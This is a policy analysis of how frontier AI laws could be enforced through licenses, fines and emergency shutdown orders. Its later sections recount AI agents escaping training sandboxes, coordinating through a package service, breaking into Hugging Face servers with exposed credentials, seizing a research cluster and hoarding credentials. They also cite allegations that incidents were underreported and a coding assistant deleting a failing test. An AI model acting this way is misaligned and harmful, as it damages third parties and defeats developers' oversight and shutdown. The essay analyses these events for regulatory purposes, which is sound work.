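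Suspending a model that is already on sale cuts off customers at once, so giving the developer a deadline to fix a minor fault, such as a late audit, makes more sense. If users are getting help with a biological weapon, the regulator can't wait 30 days for a fix.

Revocation suits a developer that lied in its application, repeatedly broke the conditions of its license or built something that nobody knows how to make safe. For most other failings, suspension gives the developer a stronger reason to cooperate, because it can get its license back by fixing the fault.

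The regulator should say in the suspension order what the developer has to show to be reinstated, and then check the repair itself or through an auditor. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, a substantial change to a model requires a new deployment permit, so a developer that retrained a suspended model to remove a dangerous ability might have to wait another 60 days for approval of the safer version. A fast track for safety repairs would avoid this delay.

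### Powers to block a model without licensing it

Under a license, a developer must wait for the regulator's approval, whereas a blocking power usually lets it go ahead unless the government objects. The difference matters most when an agency is short of staff or unsure about the model it is reviewing, because delay keeps the model off the market under a license but lets it through under a blocking power.

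S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require a developer to join the Energy Department's testing program and provide what the department requests. It is not a licensing bill, because the developer would not have to pass the tests, or wait for the department to send it a report on the risks, before releasing the model.

The bill's deployment ban gives the department some continuing leverage. A developer that refused a later request for weights or training data would no longer comply and could not lawfully deploy the model. Because deployment includes providing access, the developer would probably have to withdraw a model already on sale. The department could therefore, in effect, suspend a developer for withholding information, but it could not do so because the developer had built a dangerous model.

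The bill's sponsors seem to have intended this as a first stage. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times ControlAI's threshold. The Secretary could change that definition only if Congress approved the change by resolution.

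The draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September 2026 would go further. According to Stan, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The draft would come close to a license if the Secretary could block a release because that proof was missing, since the developer would have to make its case first. If the government had to prove the model unsafe, the power would be much weaker. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing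 how much power to give the government.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a way to stop or discourage dangerous releases but warns against giving regulators too much power. In October the company was promoting a bill based on its June framework. The bill would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which draws on reporting by Politico. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not affect their independence.

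These figures are close to the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, but in that act they determine what a company must report, while in this bill they would determine what the government can stop. The harder question is how likely the harm has to be. Almost any capable model has some tiny chance of helping someone cause $1 billion in damage, so the government could block nearly every frontier model if a remote chance is enough, but almost none if the agency must show that a disaster is probable. The bill would need to set a probability, or at least require the agency to consider how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, since the NotPetya malware caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017 without any help from AI.

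### Amodei's proposal to block training and impose a wait

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would cover training as well as releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the legislation on five principles and rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to a newsletter summary of the essay, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers would examine the models and could block internal training as well as releases. The law would also bar developers from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

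A power to block training would let the government act before a dangerous model exists. It would also cover the risks of theft and internal use, which a power to block only release does not.

Amodei also wants a waiting period before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, so that AI systems don't speed up their own development faster than people can check the results. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The newspaper links the difference to competitive and investor pressure. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

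A waiting period ends on a fixed date whether or not anyone has found the model safe, unless the government uses its separate power to block, so reaching the end of it does not mean the model has been approved. Its value depends on what evaluators do in the meantime. It also avoids some of the difficulties of licensing, because no official has to judge an application and no company can complain that a rival got faster treatment.

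The difference between 14 days and 90 shows why Amodei wants a law. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead with each new model, but a law that made them all wait would leave their order roughly unchanged.

To enforce the wait, the regulator would need to monitor the company's daily work closely, because Anthropic's version still lets staff use the new model for safety and security research, and much of that research can also make models more capable. For example, a technique that stops a model from making mistakes may also make it a better programmer. Amodei's plan includes outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who could see which projects were using the model. Without them, the regulator would have to rely mostly on the company's own account.

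### When registration is compulsory

Under a registration regime, the regulator has no license to revoke, but failing to register can still be illegal. A large developer that doesn't file the information required by New York's RAISE Act, as amended, breaks the law even if its model is safe. The violation is civil, not criminal, and the developer can return to compliance by filing the missing information.

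The FRONTIER Act bans companies from operating without a current statement, which is stricter than only requiring them to file one. Every day of unregistered operation is unlawful, and a court could have grounds to order the company to stop. But this pressure ends once the company files. A regulator can't use the register to keep out a company with poor security, and even a truthful entry doesn't show whether the company's models are safe.

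Lawmakers could strengthen a register by forbidding unregistered companies to operate and letting the regulator remove any company that lies or refuses an inspection. Registration would then effectively be a license that is easy to get but can be revoked. This might suit a government that doesn't yet trust its own tests enough to require approval in advance.

### What revocation can stop

Revocation works best on a training run in progress, because stopping the run keeps the model from becoming more capable. The unfinished model still exists, though, and one that is 80 percent trained may already be dangerous. Revocation also works well on a hosted service, because the developer can end public access within hours.

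In both cases the company keeps the weights. If the order only bans further training or public access, the company can still use the model for its own research, including research on its successor. The deployment ban in S. 2938 has this gap.

The Center for AI Policy proposes a separate permit for weights, so a company that lost it would have no right to keep the model. But a regulator could not easily confirm that every copy was gone, because weights are files that an employee can copy. Deleting the model would also destroy evidence that researchers may need to find out what went wrong. Instead of ordering deletion, a regulator would often do better to require the company to move the weights to secure storage, use them only for supervised testing and record every access. Inspectors would still need to know where all the copies were.

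A regulator can do little to withdraw model weights once they are published. It can revoke the developer's permission to publish later versions and order it to take down its download page, but other people will still have copies, many of them abroad. Even if the law banned unlicensed possession, officials would have to find thousands of individual users.

Regulators therefore have to decide on open weights before publication. The Center for AI Policy's bill requires officials to weigh the danger that an open model could never be withdrawn against the benefits of transparent and collaborative development, and it forbids automatic refusals. Zvi thinks the bill's criteria make refusal unavoidable. A developer cannot trace the users of a published model, monitor it, shut it down or prevent others from modifying it, and others can train away its safeguards. The opposing view is that the risks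 are small enough for the benefits to outweigh them. That is a reasonable argument about a particular model, but a regulator can't undo a mistaken approval of open release, so it should demand stronger evidence than it would for a hosted model.

### Licensees that others depend on

A clear legal power is of little use if the regulator is afraid to use it. Suppose a hospital network relies on one company's model to summarize patient records, a large bank uses it to detect fraud, and the military uses it to plan supplies. Revoking the company's license could interrupt all three at once. They could switch to another provider, but they would have to test the replacement and adapt their software, and rivals might not have enough chips to serve everyone.

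A company's license becomes safer as it wins more customers, and the company knows this, so the threat of revocation may not deter it much. A regulator would probably still act against a model that was about to cause a catastrophe. It would be much less likely to revoke a license over repeated security failings that had not yet hurt anyone, even though revocation could still prevent harm at that point.

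Suspending only one model is easier because, if the newest version has a dangerous flaw, the developer can move customers back to the previous one. The older version may be slower or less capable, but a hospital that relies on the model can keep running. This works only if the developer still has the older version ready to serve and it doesn't share the flaw. A license could require developers to keep a tested fallback available.

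A ban on new releases may be the most credible penalty, because nobody yet depends on an unreleased model. Existing customers would lose nothing at first, but the company would fall behind its competitors. The leading companies are only months apart, so a six-month ban would hurt badly. The ban should also cover new training runs and internal use, or the company could spend the six months building a better model to release when the ban ended. The ban would not address a danger in a model already on sale.

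Short license terms, such as one year, would require developers to show regularly that they still qualified, and would let officials decline to renew a license without first building a case for revocation. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, a license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency decides on a renewal application filed on time, so a regulator nervous about deciding could let the company continue indefinitely. Congress would have to write an exception for frontier models if it wanted their licenses to expire on schedule.

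The regulator could also narrow a license instead of withdrawing it. The Center for AI Policy's deployment permits apply to particular users, and ControlAI's application licenses would record which sectors use each model. With that information, officials could cut off anonymous members of the public and let hospitals keep using the model under supervision. This would help when the danger comes from misuse by anonymous users, but much less if the model itself had begun to evade human control, because a hospital's copy would have the same fault.

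## Civil penalties and how large they must be

A civil penalty is a fine that a company must pay for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. A regulator that is afraid to revoke a license because hospitals and banks depend on the model can fine the developer instead, and the service keeps running. The fine can be small for a late form and large for deliberate deception. But most of the fines in American frontier AI laws and bills are much too small to deter a large developer.

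### Four ways to set a fine

The simplest method is to set a maximum penalty per violation. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum per violation is known in advance, but it is the same for a company with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion. SB 53 also doesn't define a single violation. If a misleading safety statement stays on a company's website for a year, a court could count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or take a bolder reading and count one for each day, with a maximum of $365 million.

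A daily fine grows until the company complies, which gives it a reason to end the violation quickly. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill on compulsory testing, sets a minimum of $1 million a day and no maximum. The American electricity statute, as reproduced by LegalFix, instead sets a maximum of $1 million a day and requires the regulator to consider how serious the violation was and whether the company tried to fix it promptly. S. 2938 lists no such factors, so it doesn't indicate whether the fine for a 60-day violation should be $60 million or $6 billion.

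A fine based on worldwide revenue grows with the company. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Because all sales count, a company can't shrink the fine by booking revenue in another country. But the fine may then depend on revenue unrelated to AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. If the Commission counted the whole group, the maximum would be about $10.5 billion, many times what a specialized AI company would face for an equally dangerous model.

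A fine can also depend on what the model cost to train. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill covered models whose training computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California Assembly analysis, so the maximum fine for a first violation involving such a model would have started at $10 million. This method allows a large fine against a laboratory that has spent billions on training but has few sales. However, training cost is a poor guide to what a model earns. If a developer spends $200 million on a model that brings in $10 billion a year, a 10% fine is $20 million, less than one day's sales.

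| Law or bill | Status, early December 2026 | Size of the fine | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Up to $1 million per violation | Missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents, breaches of the developer's own safety framework |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Law; enforcement starts January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not registering | The same four failures, plus failure to register |
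| FRONTIER Act, and the Great American AI Act draft behind it | Bill and discussion draft | Around $1 million | Mainly failures to report or cooperate |
| S. 2938 | Bill | At least $1 million a day | Staying out of the testing program, withholding material, deploying without complying |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Daily fines | Breaches of the shutdown duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, including safety duties; refusing information or access |
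| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

The California legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to another California Assembly analysis. New York lowered its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The fine for operating in New York without registering is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register, so the fines for a full year without registering would be less than 0.1% of a company's revenue.

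Fines from several states can add up. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave duties under other laws in place, so California and New York could each sue over the same misleading statement. Illinois now has a frontier law too. But a second or third fine of about $1 million makes little difference to a company with billions in revenue.

### Bad paperwork and dangerous models

Three of the four failures that California and New York punish concern information. A company that releases a dangerous model but describes it accurately and files everything on time commits none of those three.

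Fining a company for the fourth failure, breaking its own safety framework, comes closest to penalizing it for an unsafe model. If the company promises in its framework to keep a model off the market until certain safeguards work, the state can fine it for releasing the model anyway. But the company writes the framework, so it can promise very little, or weaken a promise and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Larger fines for broken promises could therefore encourage vaguer promises. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would reduce this problem by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

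Both states also excuse a false statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This protects a developer whose careful tests missed a risk. Depending on what a court considers reasonable, it may also protect one that ran too few tests to find the risk.

S. 2938 has no penalty for bad test results. Article 101 of the EU AI Act goes further by letting the Commission fine developers of the most powerful models for intentionally or negligently failing to meet the Act's requirement to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if all their documents are accurate. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

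SB 1047 reserved its percentage fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. That would have spared companies large fines for paperwork violations. But the state could not have imposed the percentage fines until harm occurred, unless it could prove an imminent threat.

### How large a fine must be

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if:

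chance of detection × fine > gain from the breach

A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue releases a model 60 days before the rules allow. If the model's sales are worth 20% of that revenue, or $10 billion a year, the early release brings forward about $1.6 billion in sales. If the developer expects a 50% chance of detection, the fine must exceed about $3.3 billion to deter it.

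The table applies the fines to this example. The row for SB 1047 assumes that the model cost $1 billion to train.

| Basis of the fine | Fine | Expected cost at 50% detection | Expected cost as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.03% |
| S. 2938, minimum for 60 days | $60 million | $30 million | 2% |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | $50 million | 3% |
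| EU AI Act, maximum | $1.5 billion | $750 million | 46% |
| Fine needed for deterrence | $3.3 billion | $1.6 billion | 100% |

Only the EU maximum comes close to the gain, and it would fall slightly short even if detection were certain. With a 50% chance of detection, it would deter this developer from releasing up to about 27 days early.

The minimum fine in S. 2938 is too low to deter a breach, however long it lasts, because the developer gains about $27 million a day and pays $1 million a day. Deterrence would take a fine of about $55 million a day, which the bill permits but a developer planning a breach has no particular reason to expect. On the same assumptions, the minimum would deter only companies with annual revenue below about $900 million.

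The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Running a model for customers is expensive, so the company's profit is smaller than its sales. If those costs take half of the extra revenue, the gain falls to about $820 million and the necessary fine to about $1.6 billion, just above the EU maximum. But customers who sign up during the 60 days may stay for years, which would make the gain much larger.

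The chance of detection must also include the chance that the regulator can prove the breach and win in court. For a public release, 50% may be too low, because everyone can see the product. For secret internal use, 10% may be more realistic, and the fine would then have to exceed $16 billion, about a third of the company's annual revenue. Governments rarely fine a company that much. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, through inspections or whistleblowers, would cut the necessary fine by four-fifths.

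Regulators also tend to stay well below the legal maximum. In 2023 the Irish privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was the largest yet under EU privacy law, but it was about 1% of Meta's revenue, and the law allowed 4%. A developer that expected similar treatment under Article 101 would plan for a fine much smaller than the 3% maximum.

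If the company must also surrender its profits from the breach, the fine can be smaller. In the example, a developer that has to give back the $1.6 billion needs a further fine of just over $1.6 billion, instead of $3.3 billion. Surrendering the profits isn't enough by itself, because the company would break even if the regulator caught it and come out ahead if not.

### California's case against OpenAI

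No fine under SB 53 or Article 101 appears to have become public by early December 2026. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the Commission could not fine developers under Article 101 until August.

The most prominent American case so far relies on much older law. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a civil code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

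The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The company pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has added since the attack.

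State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, a serious intrusion but not an injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The FRONTIER Act would remove the gap by treating any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. Ziosi, writing a week before the lawsuit, lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to fix.

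The allegations about OpenAI's honesty fit SB 53 better. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and ignoring its internal policies. A breach of SB 53 could also count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine, but under the older laws Bonta is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits, and court orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would do more for safety than a $1 million fine.

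Bonta also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. A single consumer law case can involve hundreds of thousands of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication. At $2,500, it would take about 1.3 million violations to reach the $3.3 billion in the example above. ChatGPT has enough users to reach that number if a judge counted every misled customer as a violation, but judges have wide discretion over the count.

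Florida similarly sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer protection law, among other claims. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

Private groups can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, although only public prosecutors can collect its civil penalties. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

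California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. California's SB 53 sets no fine for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. In the EU, a developer that gave the Commission incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Harm that no company can pay for

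A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $200 million, because it would go bankrupt before it could pay for all the damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and a larger fine after the disaster doesn't solve it.

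A regulator can partly avoid the problem by fining developers for careless acts rather than for the disasters that result. A developer can afford a $3 billion fine for skipping a required safety test, and the regulator can impose it before a disaster happens. This is a good argument for fining breaches of safety duties before they cause harm, as the EU does, but this approach requires the regulator to know which precautions matter.

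Compulsory insurance, which the Center for AI Policy's model bill lists as a possible permit condition, is another answer. An insurer that had to pay for damage would want to inspect the developer and charge more for poor security, so the developer would pay for its risks as it took them. But insurers limit how much they will cover, and they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. A $5 billion policy would leave most of a $10 trillion loss uncovered. The law should also prevent developers from insuring against fines, since the insurer would then pay the fine instead of the developer.

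### Small companies and honest mistakes

S. 2938 has no revenue threshold. It covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the bill's compute threshold for use in commerce, as well as the company that trained the model. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue that adapted a large open model could owe a year's revenue after 20 days. The minimum penalty is the same whether the startup hid the model or misunderstood a request for documents. A cautious startup might therefore avoid large models, even safe ones.

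Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses cover only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with huge investments and almost no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models without facing those fines.

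The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold would cover some well-funded laboratories that the state laws do not, but not those with almost no sales. The Under Secretary could raise the act's thresholds but not lower them, so if dangerous models became cheap to build, only Congress could extend the rules to their developers.

Some laws protect companies that make honest mistakes by letting them correct a violation before they can be penalized. Texas's general AI law, for example, gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act's main penalty clause contains such a right. A right to correct makes sense for a late filing, because the state still gets the document and the delay does little harm. But it would reward a developer for releasing a model too early, because the developer could sell the model until the regulator noticed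 and then keep the customers. A law could apply the right only to filing errors and let each company use it only once.

### Repeat offenders and release bans

Even a very large fine can become an ordinary expense. In 2019 Facebook's shares rose on the news that the Federal Trade Commission had approved a $5 billion settlement over privacy violations. The fine was about 9% of the company's revenue for the previous year, but investors had expected it and could see that the business would survive.

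Higher fines for repeat violations are meant to stop companies from budgeting for the fines. New York triples its maximum after the first violation, and SB 1047 would have done the same. But tripling a $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that stood to gain $1.6 billion. Even if a $1 million fine doubled with every breach, it would not exceed $3.3 billion until the thirteenth. Escalation works only if the first fine is already large enough to matter to the company, so it makes more sense to start from a share of revenue.

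Regulators can also combine a fine with a ban on the developer's next release. With a ban, nobody has to calculate the developer's gain. If the developer in the example gained 60 days on its competitors and had a 50% chance of detection, a ban of a little over 120 days would cancel the expected advantage, provided that the next model was worth about as much. The ban's cost to the developer rises automatically with its sales.

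S. 2938 already combines a deployment ban with a daily fine in a limited way. The ban gives a company that sells $27 million of access a day a much stronger reason to hand over its weights than the fine does. But the ban ends as soon as the developer complies, so it doesn't take back what the developer gained from an earlier breach. To do that, the law would have to let the regulator keep a release ban in force for a fixed period after the developer complied.

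## Emergency orders to halt training or deployment

An emergency order is a binding instruction to stop or limit an activity at once, with the hearing or appeal coming afterwards. Fines and release bans come after a breach, often after months of investigation, but a model that is breaking into hospital computers must be stopped the same day. Unlike a decision to block a planned release, an emergency order usually takes away something people already use, and officials have to act on evidence they have had little time to check.

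Congress has not yet passed a law authorizing emergency orders to halt the training or deployment of AI models. The main proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop two models.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that operates a powerful AI system, or a product containing one, and offers it to third parties through a hosted service or programming interface. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Because the company need not have developed the system, the bill could cover a cloud company that hosts another developer's model. A company that only posts model weights for download may not be covered.

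A system is powerful enough to be covered if the computation used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or very roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP. This is between ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 in S. 2938. As cloud prices fall, $100 million buys more computation, so an existing model could fall below the threshold and no longer be covered by the law.

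The bill does not say whether its revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's powerful systems combined. If a court applied it to each model, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year and would escape the law until at least the following January. A court would more likely combine the revenue, but the bill should say so. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, and could clarify the test then.

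### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds, and none of them counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws):

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
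- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Of the bill's covered incidents, only the type involving deaths or economic damage requires any harm. The definition of lost control is especially broad, since a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Under a literal reading of the bill, large developers would have covered incidents every day and would have to report each one within 15 days.

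The emergency powers mostly don't cover misuse by people. If a criminal persuades a model to write malware, the model is doing what its user asked and has not escaped anyone's control. The government would probably have to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and then show that the developer did not intend what the model did.

### From a finding to a shutdown

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither can veto it. The Secretary must then determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Some supporters describe a wider power. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses that phrase in a passage about the shutdown tools that companies must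 maintain, not in the one about government orders.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because the Secretary can act on a loss of control even if it has caused no harm. If an agent disables its monitor, the Secretary can shut it down before it does any damage. But if testers only discover that the agent is able to disable its monitor, the Secretary has to wait.

The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the people who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

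A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, remote monitoring data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill also gives the official in charge subpoena power.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order.

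After notice and a hearing, fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of civil penalties earns $27 million a day from its model, so it would still take in more than it paid if it ignored the order and received the maximum fine. The Attorney General could also sue, which is a stronger threat because a company that defied a judge would risk punishment for contempt of court. The bill forgives trivial violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days.

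### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test of the bill is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to training runs that began in May. These runs used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Many of the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

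On May 12 an agent left a note in Artifactory, a service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began using the service as a message board, and on May 26 an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory security incident in early July did not understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

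By then the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator access to several server clusters.

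Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's alarm went off only on July 19, when the agents also gained full control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs that day, linked the runs to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21. It later quarantined the main model's weights and delayed other training runs.

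The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

### Would the bill have applied?

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to this incident, but the text it published is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

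OpenAI would have had several arguments against an order. The agents attacked during a hacking evaluation, which would ordinarily count as structured testing. OpenAI had told them to solve the tasks, so it could argue that it had authorized their goal, though not their methods. The main model was also unavailable to third parties, and the damage was probably far below $100 million.

The government could reply that the third-party condition applies to the company, not each model. OpenAI meets it by selling other powerful systems, and the definition of a covered system depends only on how much computation went into the system. On this reading, an internal prototype is covered if it belongs to a company with large commercial sales.

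The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's environment. As for goals, OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials for the group. The government's case is weakest on testing, because the bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming and doesn't define "other structured testing". A court could decide that a badly controlled evaluation is still a test.

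The case for coverage seems slightly stronger, because otherwise a company could avoid an order by pointing out that the disaster began as a test. But officials shouldn't have to settle this question during an attack. Congress could resolve it by adding a sentence stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects computers or people outside the test environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that CISA would determine which incidents count, but Congress would have to make this change because the published text lets CISA update only the definitions of companies and systems.

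The bill applies more easily to the events in May. Reinforcement learning is training rather than testing, so the exclusion doesn't obviously apply, and an agent that gets around an internet block is arguably escaping a safety restriction. If what the team noticed counts as the company's knowledge, a report would have been due around mid-June, almost a month before the attack. An alert official reading that report could have asked why the agents were online.

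An order in late July would have achieved much less, because Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and OpenAI was already stopping the runs. OpenAI had also voluntarily paused another pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An emergency order matters most when a company refuses to stop or doesn't believe anything is wrong. It can also stop the wrong model. Officials who knew only that "an OpenAI model" was responsible might have shut down GPT-5.6 Sol for its customers while the prototype kept running.

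### Stopping a training run

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention training, but an order under it could stop some training. A model produces answers throughout reinforcement learning, so an order to stop inference would halt the run. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, doesn't depend on inference in this way. To stop it, the Secretary would have to argue that the power to "shut down" a system includes the power to stop building it. A model early in its training may also fall outside the bill because it hasn't yet used $100 million of computation.

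The emergency powers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill cover training and hardware. They fit the rest of the bill, under which the agency issues permits for chips and training runs and so already knows where they are and who controls them. Authority over hardware is also useful when the software can't be trusted. OpenAI's agents had administrator control of a cluster that supported their own virtual machines, so they might have been able to interfere with a shutdown command sent through it. Cutting electricity to the chips would not have depended on that software. But it also stops everything else running on those machines, including other customers' work if the developer rents its chips.

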